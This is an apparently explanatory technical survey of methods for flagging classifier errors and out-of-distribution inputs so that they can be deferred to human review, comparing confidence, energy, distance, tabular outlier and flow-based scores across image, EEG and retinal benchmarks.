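Feature *a* is high for cats and low for dogs. Feature *b* is high when the photograph shows the fur, eyes and ears of either animal. The training set has four cats, with (*a*, *b*) at (0, 4), (0, 8), (2, 4) and (2, 8), and four dogs, at (0, 4), (0, 8), (−2, 4) and (−2, 8). Two of the cats have the same features as two of the dogs.

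| | Ordinary cat | Cat or dog, hard to tell | Airplane | Drawing of a cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features (*a*, *b*) | (2, 5) | (0, 7) | (2, 1) | (5, 6) |
| Logits (cat, dog) | 7, 3 | 7, 7 | 3, −1 | 11, 1 |
| MSP | 98.2% | 50% | 98.2% | 99.995% |
| Entropy | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.0005 |
| Energy | −7.02 | −7.69 | −3.02 | −11.00 |
| Distance to nearest class centroid | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
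| Distance to nearest training photograph | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

A low MSP marks a sample as suspicious, as does a high value of any other score. The network labels the ordinary cat and the drawing correctly, but it mislabels the airplane as a cat, and its label for the second photograph is only a guess. A good score for deferral would flag the airplane and the second photograph and keep the other two, but none of these six does.

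### Scores from the classifier's output

Three of the scores need only the logits *v*ₖ or the softmax probabilities *p*ₖ:

MSP = largest *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ = exp(*v*ₖ) / Σ exp(*v*ⱼ)

entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

energy = −ln Σ exp(*v*ₖ)

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) flags the photograph that could be either animal, but it gives the airplane the same 98.2% confidence as the real cat. This happens because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and the two logits differ by 4 for both the airplane and the cat.

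With two labels, entropy ranks inputs in the same order as MSP. With more labels, it also reflects how the remaining probability is spread. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% have the same MSP as 50%, 25% and 25%, but the first set has an entropy of 0.69 and the second 1.04.

Energy keeps the overall size of the logits, which softmax removes. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) derives the exact relation:

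ln MSP = largest logit + energy

For the ordinary cat, this is 7 − 7.02 = −0.02, the logarithm of 0.982. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), which proposed the score, gives a real example of the problem with the cat and the airplane. The network's confidence was 1.0 on an ID image and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

Training explains part of this difference. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that the usual training loss pushes energy down on the training data. But the loss does not keep energy high elsewhere, and any input with exaggerated class features will have a very low energy, as the drawing does. Energy is also a poor guide to ambiguity. The photograph that could be either animal has a lower energy than the ordinary cat, and so seems less suspicious, because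 two large logits lower the energy more than one does.

Disagreement between several networks can separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity. If a team trains an ensemble and averages its probabilities, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement

If two networks both give "cat" a probability of 50%, the total entropy is 0.69 and the disagreement is zero, so the input is ambiguous. If one network instead gives 99% and the other 1%, the total is still 0.69, but disagreement accounts for 0.64 of it, which suggests an unfamiliar input.

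An ensemble multiplies the cost of training. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, use copies of a single network saved during training instead. They compare each copy's label with the final one, and reject inputs with too much disagreement late in training. In its simplest form, the score is

score = the last checkpoint at which the label differed from the final label

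With 50 checkpoints, an input whose label last changed after checkpoint 46 is more suspicious than one whose label last changed after checkpoint 5. The method needs only one training run, but the team has to save the checkpoints and run each input through all of them. Like an ensemble, it misses an error when every copy gives the same wrong label.

### Distances inside the network

A distance score measures how far a test input's hidden-layer features **z** are from those of the training inputs. The simplest is the distance from **z** to the nearest class centroid, where the centroid **μ**_c is the average feature vector of class *c*. In the example, the centroids are (1, 6) for cats and (−1, 6) for dogs.

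Plain distance treats every direction alike. The Mahalanobis distance also takes into account how much the features normally vary, through their covariance matrix Σ:

distance = smallest over *c* of √[(**z** − **μ**_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**z** − **μ**_c)]

Within each class of the example, *a* has a standard deviation of 1 and *b* has a standard deviation of 2, so a difference in *b* counts half as much as an equal difference in *a* in Mahalanobis distance. The airplane is farther from its nearest centroid than the drawing is in plain distance, but closer in Mahalanobis distance.

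A centroid describes a class poorly if the class forms several clusters, such as dogs photographed indoors and outdoors. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem by measuring the distance from a new input to its *k*-th closest training input (*k* is 1 in the example). It needs no class labels beyond those used to train the network, but the system has to store the training features and search them for every new input.

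All three distances are identical for the ordinary cat and the ambiguous animal, so none of them can detect the tie. They also flag the drawing, which the network labels correctly. A shift can even make inputs look more typical. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, filtering the slow waves out of brain recordings usually moved them closer to the class centroids, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.15 to 0.35 for detecting the filtered recordings.

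### Outlier scores for tables

Isolation forest and COPOD, which Huynh and colleagues compared with DAGnosis, learn from the training table what ordinary records look like, without using the classifier or the labels.

An isolation forest builds many trees from small random samples of the table. Each tree repeatedly picks a column at random and splits it at a random value, until every record is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. If *h* is the average number of splits needed to isolate a record, the score is

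score = 2^(−*h*/*c*)

where *c* is the number of splits expected for a typical record, about 10.2 for the common sample size of 256. A record that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes four scores 0.76. Odd combinations of values can raise the score, but only if the random splits fall on the right columns. In a table with 100 columns, most splits will fall on others.

COPOD adds up how extreme each value is in its own column. For column *j*, let *L*ⱼ be the share of training records at or below the value and *R*ⱼ the share at or above it. The score is the largest of three sums:

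Σ −ln *L*ⱼ, Σ −ln *R*ⱼ, and Σ −ln *S*ⱼ

where *S*ⱼ is *L*ⱼ or *R*ⱼ, depending on which side of the column has the longer tail.

The sums don't account for how the columns relate to each other. Suppose that 45 kg is at the 2nd percentile of weight and 190 cm is at the 98th percentile of height. A person with both measurements scores −ln 0.02 − ln 0.98 = 3.9. Someone at the 98th percentile of both, who is simply large, scores 7.8. COPOD therefore rates the plausible record as much more anomalous than the implausible one. A team looking for inconsistent records should combine COPOD with a method that checks features against each other.

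### Generative models for signals and images

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs, again without labels. Many such models can compute a density p(*x*) for a new input, and the obvious flagging score is −ln p(*x*), which is high where the density is low.

Flagging low-density samples often fails because simple inputs get high densities. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a model on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on images of house numbers. A random house number got a lower density than a random CIFAR-10 photograph only about 10% of the time. In the brain recordings, completely flat segments had the highest densities. A flat signal often means a disconnected electrode, so a density threshold could keep the recordings that a clinic most needs to discard.

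One explanation is that, in high dimensions, the point of highest density can be very different from a typical sample. A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If these were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the density would be highest where all of them are zero. But nearly every image drawn this way would be a vector with a length between 53 and 58, close to √3,072 ≈ 55.4, and practically none would be near zero.

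Typicality tests correct for this by flagging densities that are unusually high as well as unusually low:

score = | −ln p(*x*) − *H* |

where *H* is the average of −ln p(*x*) over the training data. The correction has its own cost. Bomatter and colleagues found that the inputs it rated most suspicious were ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds. It also misses any unfamiliar input whose density happens to be average.

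Bomatter and colleagues propose training a flow and testing the noise it recovers from an image, rather than using the density. A flow is a model that turns random noise into realistic images through a smooth, reversible process, so running it backwards turns an image into noise. If the flow has learned the training distribution, an ordinary image should become a list of *D* numbers *Z* that look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One image supplies thousands of numbers, enough for a statistical test.

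Their method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), runs two tests. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted numbers with the normal distribution, whose cumulative probability is Φ:

AD = −*D* − Σ [(2*i* − 1)/*D*] · [ln Φ(*Z*₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(*Z*₍D+1−i₎))]

The other test looks for patterns in the order of the numbers. It measures the power at each frequency, then divides the standard deviation of these powers by their mean. Pure noise gives a ratio of about 1, and repeated structure, such as a checkerboard, gives a higher one. SITN converts both tests' results to percentiles on held-out ID data and takes the larger.

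Because a second test adds false flags, Bomatter and colleagues recalibrate the combined score on in-distribution data. SITN still has difficulty with large areas of constant background, which keep their shape in the noise even in ordinary images. It was also weak at detecting images with altered contrast or added fog.

### The "wrong questions" argument

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* objects to any OOD detector built on a classifier trained only on ID data. Distance scores measure whether an input's features are far from those in training, and confidence scores measure whether the classifier is uncertain about the label. Neither measures whether the input comes from another distribution. The paper argues that changing the formula for the score cannot fix this, because training does not require a classifier to learn anything beyond what separates its own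 classes.

Distance scores fail when the network gives unfamiliar inputs familiar features. The researchers trained a network to 95% accuracy on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The equivalent in the invented example would be a fox with features (2, 5), which would get the same value as the ordinary cat on all six scores.

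The researchers also estimated how well any feature-based score could do by training a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images. A real detector would not have the OOD images in advance. Even with them, the classifier's error was still above 5% on a difficult OOD set when it used features from the largest network they tried, which had learned from internet-scale data. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average, but finding them required OOD data, and directions chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

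Confidence scores fail because uncertainty about the label is different from uncertainty about where an input came from. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence it had on real trucks. Conversely, many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so networks rightly assign low confidence to any one label. Using confidence to separate these photographs from out-of-distribution images gave an AUROC of only about 0.6.

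The objection also applies to ensembles. Training on more in-distribution data makes the members agree more closely, even on inputs unlike anything in the training set. When the researchers enlarged the training set for an approximate Bayesian classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, its out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching that of a single network.

Generative models estimate the density of inputs, p(*x*), directly. But by Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OOD depends on p(*x* | OOD)/p(*x*), and these models estimate only the denominator. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, from 10 breeds of cat and 1,000 breeds of dog. A model that learns the breeds would assign a typical dog a likelihood 100 times lower than a typical cat's, though neither is OOD.

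For deferral, however, a sign of likely error may be what a team wants. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) assign no loss to a correct prediction, a loss of β to a misclassified in-distribution input, and a loss of 1 − β to an out-of-distribution input that the system keeps. Under this loss, a score does not have to distinguish misclassified in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution ones.

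This answers the complaint about ambiguous photographs, because the network is more likely to mislabel them. It also answers some of the complaints about missed OOD inputs. In one of the paper's tests, a language model classified pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. At a threshold that kept 95% of the ordinary pairs, MSP also kept 95.6% of pairs from a dataset of image captions. But those pairs have the same three possible labels, so the model may have labelled many of them correctly, and deferring the correctly labelled ones would waste a reviewer's time.

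The reply does not cover the dogs that the network labeled as trucks with high confidence. Deferring by confidence score would keep those wrong labels, so the argument still matters for deferral wherever a classifier can receive inputs from classes that were not in its training data.

Xia and Bouganis also show why a better OOD detector can be worse for deferral. In their experiment with 200 ImageNet classes, energy separated ID from OOD images better than MSP did, but mainly because it gave more normal scores to misclassified ID images, which should be deferred. It was no better than MSP at separating OOD images from correctly classified ID images.

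### One fused score or two thresholds

In the invented example, MSP flags the ambiguous animal and energy flags the airplane, so a team would want both. The team can merge them into one score or give each its own threshold.

The simplest merger is a weighted sum. Logistic fusion learns the weights from a labelled calibration set, by predicting the probability *P* that the classifier is wrong:

ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *w*₀ + *w*₁ · *s*₁ + *w*₂ · *s*₂

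The weights depend on the errors in that set. If it contains no unfamiliar inputs, a distance score may get a weight near zero, even though it would be useful after deployment. A sum also trades one score against another at the same rate for every input. A low distance can offset low confidence, so the system may keep an ambiguous input because its features are typical.

Xia and Bouganis designed Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC) to avoid this trade-off. It starts from a confidence score such as MSP and lets a second score increase the suspicion. With their suggested settings, it amounts to

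suspicion = (1 − MSP) · (1 + exp(−(*t* + 3)))

where *t* is the number of standard deviations by which the second score lies above its ID average. The second score should be lower for OOD inputs. One of their choices is the sum of the absolute values of the features.

For an average input, *t* is 0 and the multiplier is 1.05, so the result depends almost entirely on MSP. At three standard deviations below average the multiplier is 2, and at six it is 21. The second score can therefore raise suspicion a great deal but hardly lower it, so including it does little harm if it turns out to be useless.

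In the example, the feature sums have a training average of 7 and a standard deviation of 2.2. The airplane's sum is 3, which raises its suspicion from 1.8% to 2.3%, while the ordinary cat's suspicion rises to 1.9%. SIRC now ranks the two photographs that should go to a reviewer above the two that should not, but the margin is small. A threshold low enough to flag the airplane would also flag any cat with an average feature sum and an MSP below 97.8%. When MSP is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the suspicion is zero whatever the second score is.

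Two separate thresholds are easier to understand. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* describes a system that first checks whether an input belongs to the training distribution and then whether its label is trustworthy. It keeps an input only if

*s*_OOD ≥ τ_OOD and *s*_ID ≥ τ_ID

with both scores oriented so that higher is safer. Flagging any photograph with an energy above −5 or an MSP below 90% would sort the four examples perfectly. Replacing energy with a Mahalanobis distance above 2 would also send the drawing to a reviewer, who would only confirm the label.

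*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* tested such a system on two-second brain recordings, which a classifier labelled normal or abnormal. The researchers set SITN to flag about 1% of ordinary recordings, and flagged any label with a calibrated probability below 60%. They then added a copy of each recording at twice the expected sampling rate, which stretches and smooths the classifier's input.

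| Flagging rule | Ordinary recordings: coverage | Accuracy | With altered copies: coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Confidence (MSP) | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Confidence accounted for nearly all the gain on ordinary recordings, while SITN accounted for nearly all of it on the mixture, where it removed almost every altered copy. Judging by the figures, the classifier was right on only about 54.5% of the copies, close to guessing, so deferring them lost little. The gain would be smaller for an alteration that is harder to detect or does less damage.

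On a given test set, the best pair of thresholds can never do worse than the best single one, because a team can set one threshold low enough to have no effect. This guarantee does not hold on new data. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* chose thresholds using one kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) image and tested them on another. The pair achieved an F1 score of 26.0, compared with 24.9 for the better single threshold, but the best pair for the new images would have achieved 31.9. The best confidence threshold was 0.93 for the first kind of image and 0.37 for the second. The paper also found that adding an OOD score helped much more with OOD images that look very different from the training data than with similar ones.

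### The families compared

In the table, "labels" means labels that the flagging method needs in addition to those that trained the classifier.

| Family | Data | Labels | Access to the classifier | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, entropy | any | none | output probabilities | unfamiliar inputs with a confident wrong label |
| Energy | any, with a neural network | none | logits | ties between labels with large logits |
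| Disagreement in an ensemble or across checkpoints | any | none | several trained networks or saved copies | errors that all copies share |
| Centroid or Mahalanobis distance | any, with a neural network | none, but it reuses the class labels | hidden features | new classes that resemble a known one; ambiguous labels |
| Nearest neighbours | any, with a neural network | none | hidden features, plus those of the training set | the same as for other distances |
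| Isolation forest | tables | none | none | odd combinations among many columns |
| COPOD | tables | none | none | implausible combinations of individually common values |
| Feature-by-feature intervals | tables | none | none | ambiguous labels; changes in what the features imply |
| Likelihood | mainly signals and images | none | none | flat, smooth or otherwise simple inputs |
| Typicality | mainly signals and images | none | none | unfamiliar inputs with an average density |
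| Flow-based tests (SITN) | signals and images | none | none | ambiguous labels; changes that leave the noise looking normal |
| Logistic fusion | any | right and wrong labels on a calibration set | depends on the scores | kinds of error missing from the calibration set |
| SIRC | any, with a neural network | none | probabilities and hidden features | unfamiliar inputs with a probability of almost exactly 1 |

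## Which flagging scores did better in direct comparisons

Every family of flagging scores misses some kinds of error, so the best choice depends on which errors a classifier makes. Several studies have compared many scores on the same classifier. Their results mostly favour plain confidence for hard inputs that resemble the training data, and a separate check for inputs that differ greatly from it.

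### Altered brain recordings

*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* compared confidence scores with generative ones on two hospital datasets. The first dataset came from more than 2,300 people, and the classifier labelled two-second recordings as normal or abnormal. The second came from 1,122 people, and the classifier chose between normal, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. The researchers also trained a generative model on each dataset without labels.

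They then altered the test recordings in five ways, with three versions of each. They raised the sampling rate, shuffled the electrodes, changed the reference point for the voltages, filtered out slow waves, and filtered out fast waves. Some of these changes can happen by accident, for example when somebody plugs electrodes into the wrong sockets.

The table gives the AUROC for telling altered recordings from the originals in the larger dataset, where 0.5 is chance.

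| Alteration | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Likelihood | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate doubled | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| All electrodes shuffled | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Bipolar reference | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Waves below 8 Hz removed | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Waves above 15 Hz removed | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

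Across all 15 alterations, SITN averaged 0.90 and MSP 0.52. SITN's lowest result was 0.60, for a mild filter that removed only waves below 2 Hz. Results on the dementia dataset were similar. The researchers who ran this benchmark also developed SITN, so an independent test would be useful. But they did not tune any method on altered recordings, which makes the comparison realistic.

A flagging score needs to work in a consistent direction, which likelihood failed to do. Its AUROC of 0.02 means that recordings without fast waves nearly always had higher likelihoods than the originals. Reversing the score would fix this case but ruin the result for recordings with a changed reference, which had lower likelihoods, as expected. A team that does not know what will go wrong therefore cannot choose the direction in advance.

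To test whether good detection would help deferral, the researchers mixed original recordings with copies at twice the sampling rate, sorted the mixture by each score and measured the classifier's accuracy along the ranking. MSP barely separated copies from originals, yet accuracy rose with MSP over most of the range before falling among the most confident labels. Accuracy was close to chance among the recordings that SITN ranked as most suspicious, because nearly all of them were copies.

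Among the originals alone, MSP still predicted errors well. SITN gave little information about errors, except that accuracy dropped in the most suspicious 1% of recordings, which were probably of rare types with few training examples.

This is why the researchers' decision diagram sends a recording to a person if either score flags it. On the mixture, the classifier was right on about 53% of the recordings that MSP flagged and about 55% of those that SITN flagged, which is close to guessing. SITN raised accuracy far more because it deferred 50.5% of the mixture, while MSP deferred 10.8%.

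This comparison did not hold the number of flagged samples equal across scores. A stricter MSP threshold would probably have raised accuracy further, but it would have left many of the altered copies unflagged, since they tended to have higher confidence than the originals.

Another experiment shows how both SITN and confidence can mislead. The researchers trained a classifier on one person's recordings to tell whether that person was imagining moving the left or right hand, then applied it to eight other people. Its accuracy fell considerably on six and rose on the other two. The SITN scores marked all eight as unfamiliar, so deferring by SITN would have led to unnecessary reviews for the two on whom the classifier worked well. Average confidence was highest for those two, but third highest for the person on whom the classifier did worst, with accuracy below chance.

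In this benchmark, SITN detected the doubled sampling rate better than any score based on the classifier, even when the training set had only 125 recordings, five from each of 25 people. This matters for small clinics, which might otherwise have to rule out generative models because they usually need plenty of data. Adding recordings from new people improved detection more than adding the same number from people already in the set.

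### Adding a second score to confidence

Combining scores worked well on the brain recordings because the copies were easy to detect. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* measured how much a second score adds to MSP on photographs, including OOD photographs that resemble the training classes. The OOD images in its test sets belong to classes that the network does not know, so every label on them counts as an error. The system keeps an image only if both scores pass their thresholds. For a given pair of thresholds:

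precision = correctly labelled ID images kept / all images kept

recall = correctly labelled ID images kept / all ID images

Suppose a test set has 1,000 ID images, and the system keeps 700 that it labels correctly, 60 that it labels wrongly, and 140 OOD images. Precision is 700/900, or 77.8%, and recall is 70%, which gives an F1 of 73.7%. DS-F1, where DS stands for "double scoring", is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds reaches on the test set.

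DS-AURC applies the same idea to the risk-coverage curve. Many pairs of thresholds keep the same share *u* of the ID images, and DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest selective risk at each share:

DS-AURC = ∫₀¹ (lowest risk at *u*) d*u*

Coverage here counts only ID images. In the example, *u* is 76%. The risk is 200/900, or 22.2%, because the 140 OOD images count as errors.

The next table shows results for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. Near OOD images come from other collections of everyday objects, and far OOD images include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. GRAM compares feature statistics from several layers with their usual values. AURC values are multiplied by 1,000.

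| Scores used | F1, near | F1, far | AURC, near | AURC, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 67.42 | 57.03 | 202 | 368 |
| MSP and energy | 67.42 | 57.76 | 198 | 342 |
| MSP and Mahalanobis | 67.43 | 57.22 | 202 | 355 |
| MSP and nearest neighbours | 67.67 | 58.26 | 197 | 335 |
| MSP and GRAM | 67.42 | 59.16 | 201 | 313 |

Of the second scores in the study, the best on near images raised F1 by only 0.25 points, and the best on far images raised it by 2.13. F1 had plenty of room to improve in both cases. The network labelled 77.3% of the ID images correctly, so a perfect system would have a recall of 77.3%, a precision of 100% and an F1 of 87.2.

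GRAM was the most useful score to combine with MSP on far images, even though it did badly on its own, with an F1 of 46.09. It probably catches some images that MSP misses, and its own mistakes matter less when MSP handles the ordinary errors. A team should therefore judge a second score by how much it adds to the first.

On ImageNet, adding a second score improved the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) more than it improved F1 at the best single operating point. Adding the Mahalanobis distance reduced the AURC, where lower is better, from 241 to 226 on near images and from 98 to 77 on far ones. The largest F1 gain was 0.15 points on near images and 0.55 on far ones. The benefit therefore depends on where a team sets its thresholds.

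All of these gains are biased upward, because the evaluation uses the test labels to pick the best pair of thresholds, and that pair can never do worse than MSP alone. Even a random second score would sometimes improve the result slightly by chance, so a rise from 67.42 to 67.67 is weak evidence that the extra score helps.

One result in the study also contradicts this guarantee. An image has to pass both thresholds, so swapping the OOD score and the confidence score should not change the result. Near F1 was 67.46 with ViM, which combines features and logits, as the OOD score and MSP as the confidence score. With the two swapped, it was 47.25, well below MSP alone. The code probably restricts the range of one threshold, which is another reason not to rely on small differences.

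The study's transfer test is a fairer comparison. With thresholds chosen on CIFAR-10 photographs, adding the second score gained only 1.1 F1 points on handwritten digits. Choosing the threshold for the better single score on the digits themselves would have raised its F1 by 5.4 points, from 24.9 to 30.3.

Better training also helped more than adding a second score. The study's training method, SURE+, blends training images with one another and with textures, and averages the network's weights during training. With MSP as the only score, SURE+ raised F1 from 67.42 to 70.67 on near images and from 57.03 to 61.35 on far ones. Part of this gain comes from the network's accuracy, which rose from 77.3% to 81.7%.

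Higher accuracy does not guarantee better deferral. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image onto another, raised accuracy by half a point but lowered F1 by 1.4 points on both near and far images.

### When the better detector is worse for deferral

*One Model, Many Behaviors* examined the effect of training more closely, using 56 networks that had the same design and ImageNet training images and differed only in training method. It tested 21 OOD detectors on each network, using eight OOD datasets. Detection improved with the network's accuracy up to about 76%, the level reached with the standard training method, and then declined slightly. The combination of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did separately. A detector that works well on one network may therefore do poorly on another with the same design.

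The study also checked whether detectors confuse OOD images with mislabelled ID images. The table gives the AUROC for three scores across all networks and OOD datasets.

| Images to separate | MSP | Nearest neighbours | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled ID from OOD | 90.7% | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| Mislabelled ID from OOD | 67.7% | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Correctly labelled ID from mislabelled ID | 84.8% | 63.2% | 50.0% |

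Nearest neighbours reached 87.9% on the usual benchmark test, which is separating all ID images from OOD ones. MSP would reach about 85% on a network with 76% accuracy, because it is poor at separating mislabelled ID images from OOD images.

A deferral score needs to separate correctly labelled images from both OOD images and mislabelled ID images. The AUROC for this task is 88% for MSP, 76% for nearest neighbours and 70% for GRAM, assuming that the figures in the table are averages and that the images to defer are half OOD and half mislabelled. MSP has the highest AUROC for any mixture of the two because it does better on both kinds of image. GRAM is no better than chance at finding mislabelled ID images.

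These figures combine easy and difficult OOD datasets, so another score may well beat MSP on a particular dataset. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* gives separate results for several kinds of shift. The table shows AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
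|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Subclasses missing from training | 70.0 | 158 |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

The Mahalanobis distance did better on only two of the three sets with new classes. For those sets, the evaluation left out mislabelled ID images, which removed the errors that MSP is best at finding. Across the study's datasets, no published method beat the softmax baselines over the whole range of shifts, not even methods designed to predict errors.

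The result was the same on medical images. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) compared nine confidence scores on six datasets, including chest X-rays, retinal photographs and breast ultrasound scans. The scores included ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and distances between hidden features. They used the failure AUROC so that a score could not look better just because its classifier was more accurate. No score consistently beat the softmax baseline, and the same was true of the scores they retested with two other network designs.

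The ensembles labelled more images correctly than single networks, but were not consistently better at ranking their errors. TrustScore divides the distance to the nearest training image of another class by the distance to the nearest one of the predicted class. Bernhardt and colleagues also found that it did badly on two datasets. In both, the classes overlapped more in the network's hidden features, so the distances were less informative. A team can check for this overlap before trying a distance score.

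MSP can rank first in a comparison and still fail to improve accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images on increasingly severe shifts. On clean images, deferring the 10% of labels with the lowest confidence raised accuracy. The gain shrank to zero as the shift grew more severe, and for the most overconfident models it became negative, so deferring images at random would have been better.

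### Training a model to defer

All the scores so far come from models trained for a different task, but a team can instead train a model to decide when to defer. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two such methods with five uncertainty scores. They used 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys nerve fibres in the eye.

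Learned deferral adds "defer" to the list of labels that the network can choose. One of the two methods minimises

loss = −ln *p*(correct label) − β · ln *p*(defer)

where β controls how often the network defers. If a label is correct with true probability η for a given image, the average loss is lowest when the network gives that label a probability of η/(1 + β) and gives "defer" a probability of β/(1 + β). The network then defers whenever no label has a true probability above β. This is Chow's rule with a review cost of 1 − β, so under ideal training the method would do the same as a threshold on accurate probabilities.

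In practice, its deferral rate was harder to control. Changing the rate means retraining with a different β, and small changes in β produced large changes in the rate. This may be because most of the estimated probabilities are close to 1, so a slight change in β can move many images across the boundary. Wundram and Baumgartner trained ten models for each learned method and still had few results at high deferral rates.

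The methods were compared on balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on healthy eyes and accuracy on eyes with glaucoma. With the two learned methods, balanced accuracy rose at first but began to fall once the system deferred about 15% of the images with one method and 40% with the other. It generally rose as the system deferred more images using softmax confidence, a Bayesian neural network or SWAG, which samples several networks around the average of the weights late in training. It fell steadily with Monte Carlo dropout.

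One learned method mostly deferred eyes with glaucoma, whether or not it could label them correctly. The researchers call this an unwanted shortcut. A clinic might not mind, since a doctor would then examine most of the patients who need treatment. Balanced accuracy on the kept images doesn't measure this benefit because it leaves out the deferred patients. The test set had only about 300 eyes with glaucoma, so the results become unreliable once the system defers most of those eyes.

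The researchers then added blur or random noise to the test images. Blur made little difference for most methods. With noise, the method that had favoured glaucoma patients lowered balanced accuracy at every deferral rate, and only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved it steadily. The Bayesian network's uncertainty values were so close together that it would be hard to set a threshold, so SWAG was the most practical choice in this study. The evidence comes from one dataset and two learned methods.

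No flagging score could have made the system accurate on images from a different camera. Balanced accuracy was between 44% and 55% for all seven methods, where guessing gives 50%. An ensemble that had detected 49% of the glaucoma cases in the original test set detected 4% in the new one. The researchers did not test deferral on these images, though a clinic would want to know whether any score would have indicated that it should stop using the classifier.

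A trained selector did better when it received evidence to check. Rodriguez and Rohrbach studied models that can zoom in on part of an image before answering a question about it. Their system, SIEVES, gives a smaller model the question, the answer and the enlarged crops. The smaller model estimates whether the answer is correct, whether the crop shows the right part of the image, and whether the answer fits the crop. The final score is a weighted sum of these estimates (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1).

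The SIEVES selector was trained on answers from one open model, then used unchanged on two commercial models, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, and on five new sets of questions. The baseline was the same small model trained to predict only whether an answer was correct. At the strict error limits the paper highlights, SIEVES allowed higher coverage than the baseline in all 15 combinations of answering model and question set.

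The extra estimates helped only on unfamiliar questions. On questions similar to the training ones, average coverage over seven error limits was 26.6% with all three estimates and 26.7% with correctness alone. On the five new sets, it was 27.0% with all three and 24.1% with correctness alone. This may be because a selector trained only on correctness learns which topics or phrases go with right answers in its training data, and these patterns change elsewhere. It is easier to check in a new setting whether a crop shows the object in question.

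Coverage was still low under strict error limits. Gemini 3 Pro answered 90.1% of one set of high-resolution questions correctly, but SIEVES could keep only 14.4% of its answers when the error limit was 1%.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach also tested fixed thresholds chosen on a separate set of questions. A correct answer scored one point, a wrong answer minus two, and an abstention zero. With o3, SIEVES averaged 12.2 points per 100 questions, compared with 6.6 for the correctness-only selector.

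By the same scoring, o3 would have averaged about 7.5 points by answering every question. On one of the high-resolution sets, it was right 82.0% of the time, so answering everything would have scored 82 − 36 = 46 points, while SIEVES scored 17.9. The fixed threshold was much too strict there. The threshold helped on the two hardest sets, where o3 was right on 59% and 47% of the questions and answering everything would have lost points.

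Asking the same question several times and measuring how often the answers agree needs no training, but five answers cost $9.83 per 100 questions, compared with $1.85 for one answer and a SIEVES score. On one set, with an error limit of 5%, the model could answer 59.4% of questions using agreement and 42.6% using SIEVES. On another, with a limit of 1%, it could answer none using agreement and 5.2% using SIEVES. Weighting the five answers by their SIEVES scores raised the share answered to 69.2% on the first set and 17.8% on the second, and added 0.3% to the cost of the five answers.

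### Choosing a score for the conditions

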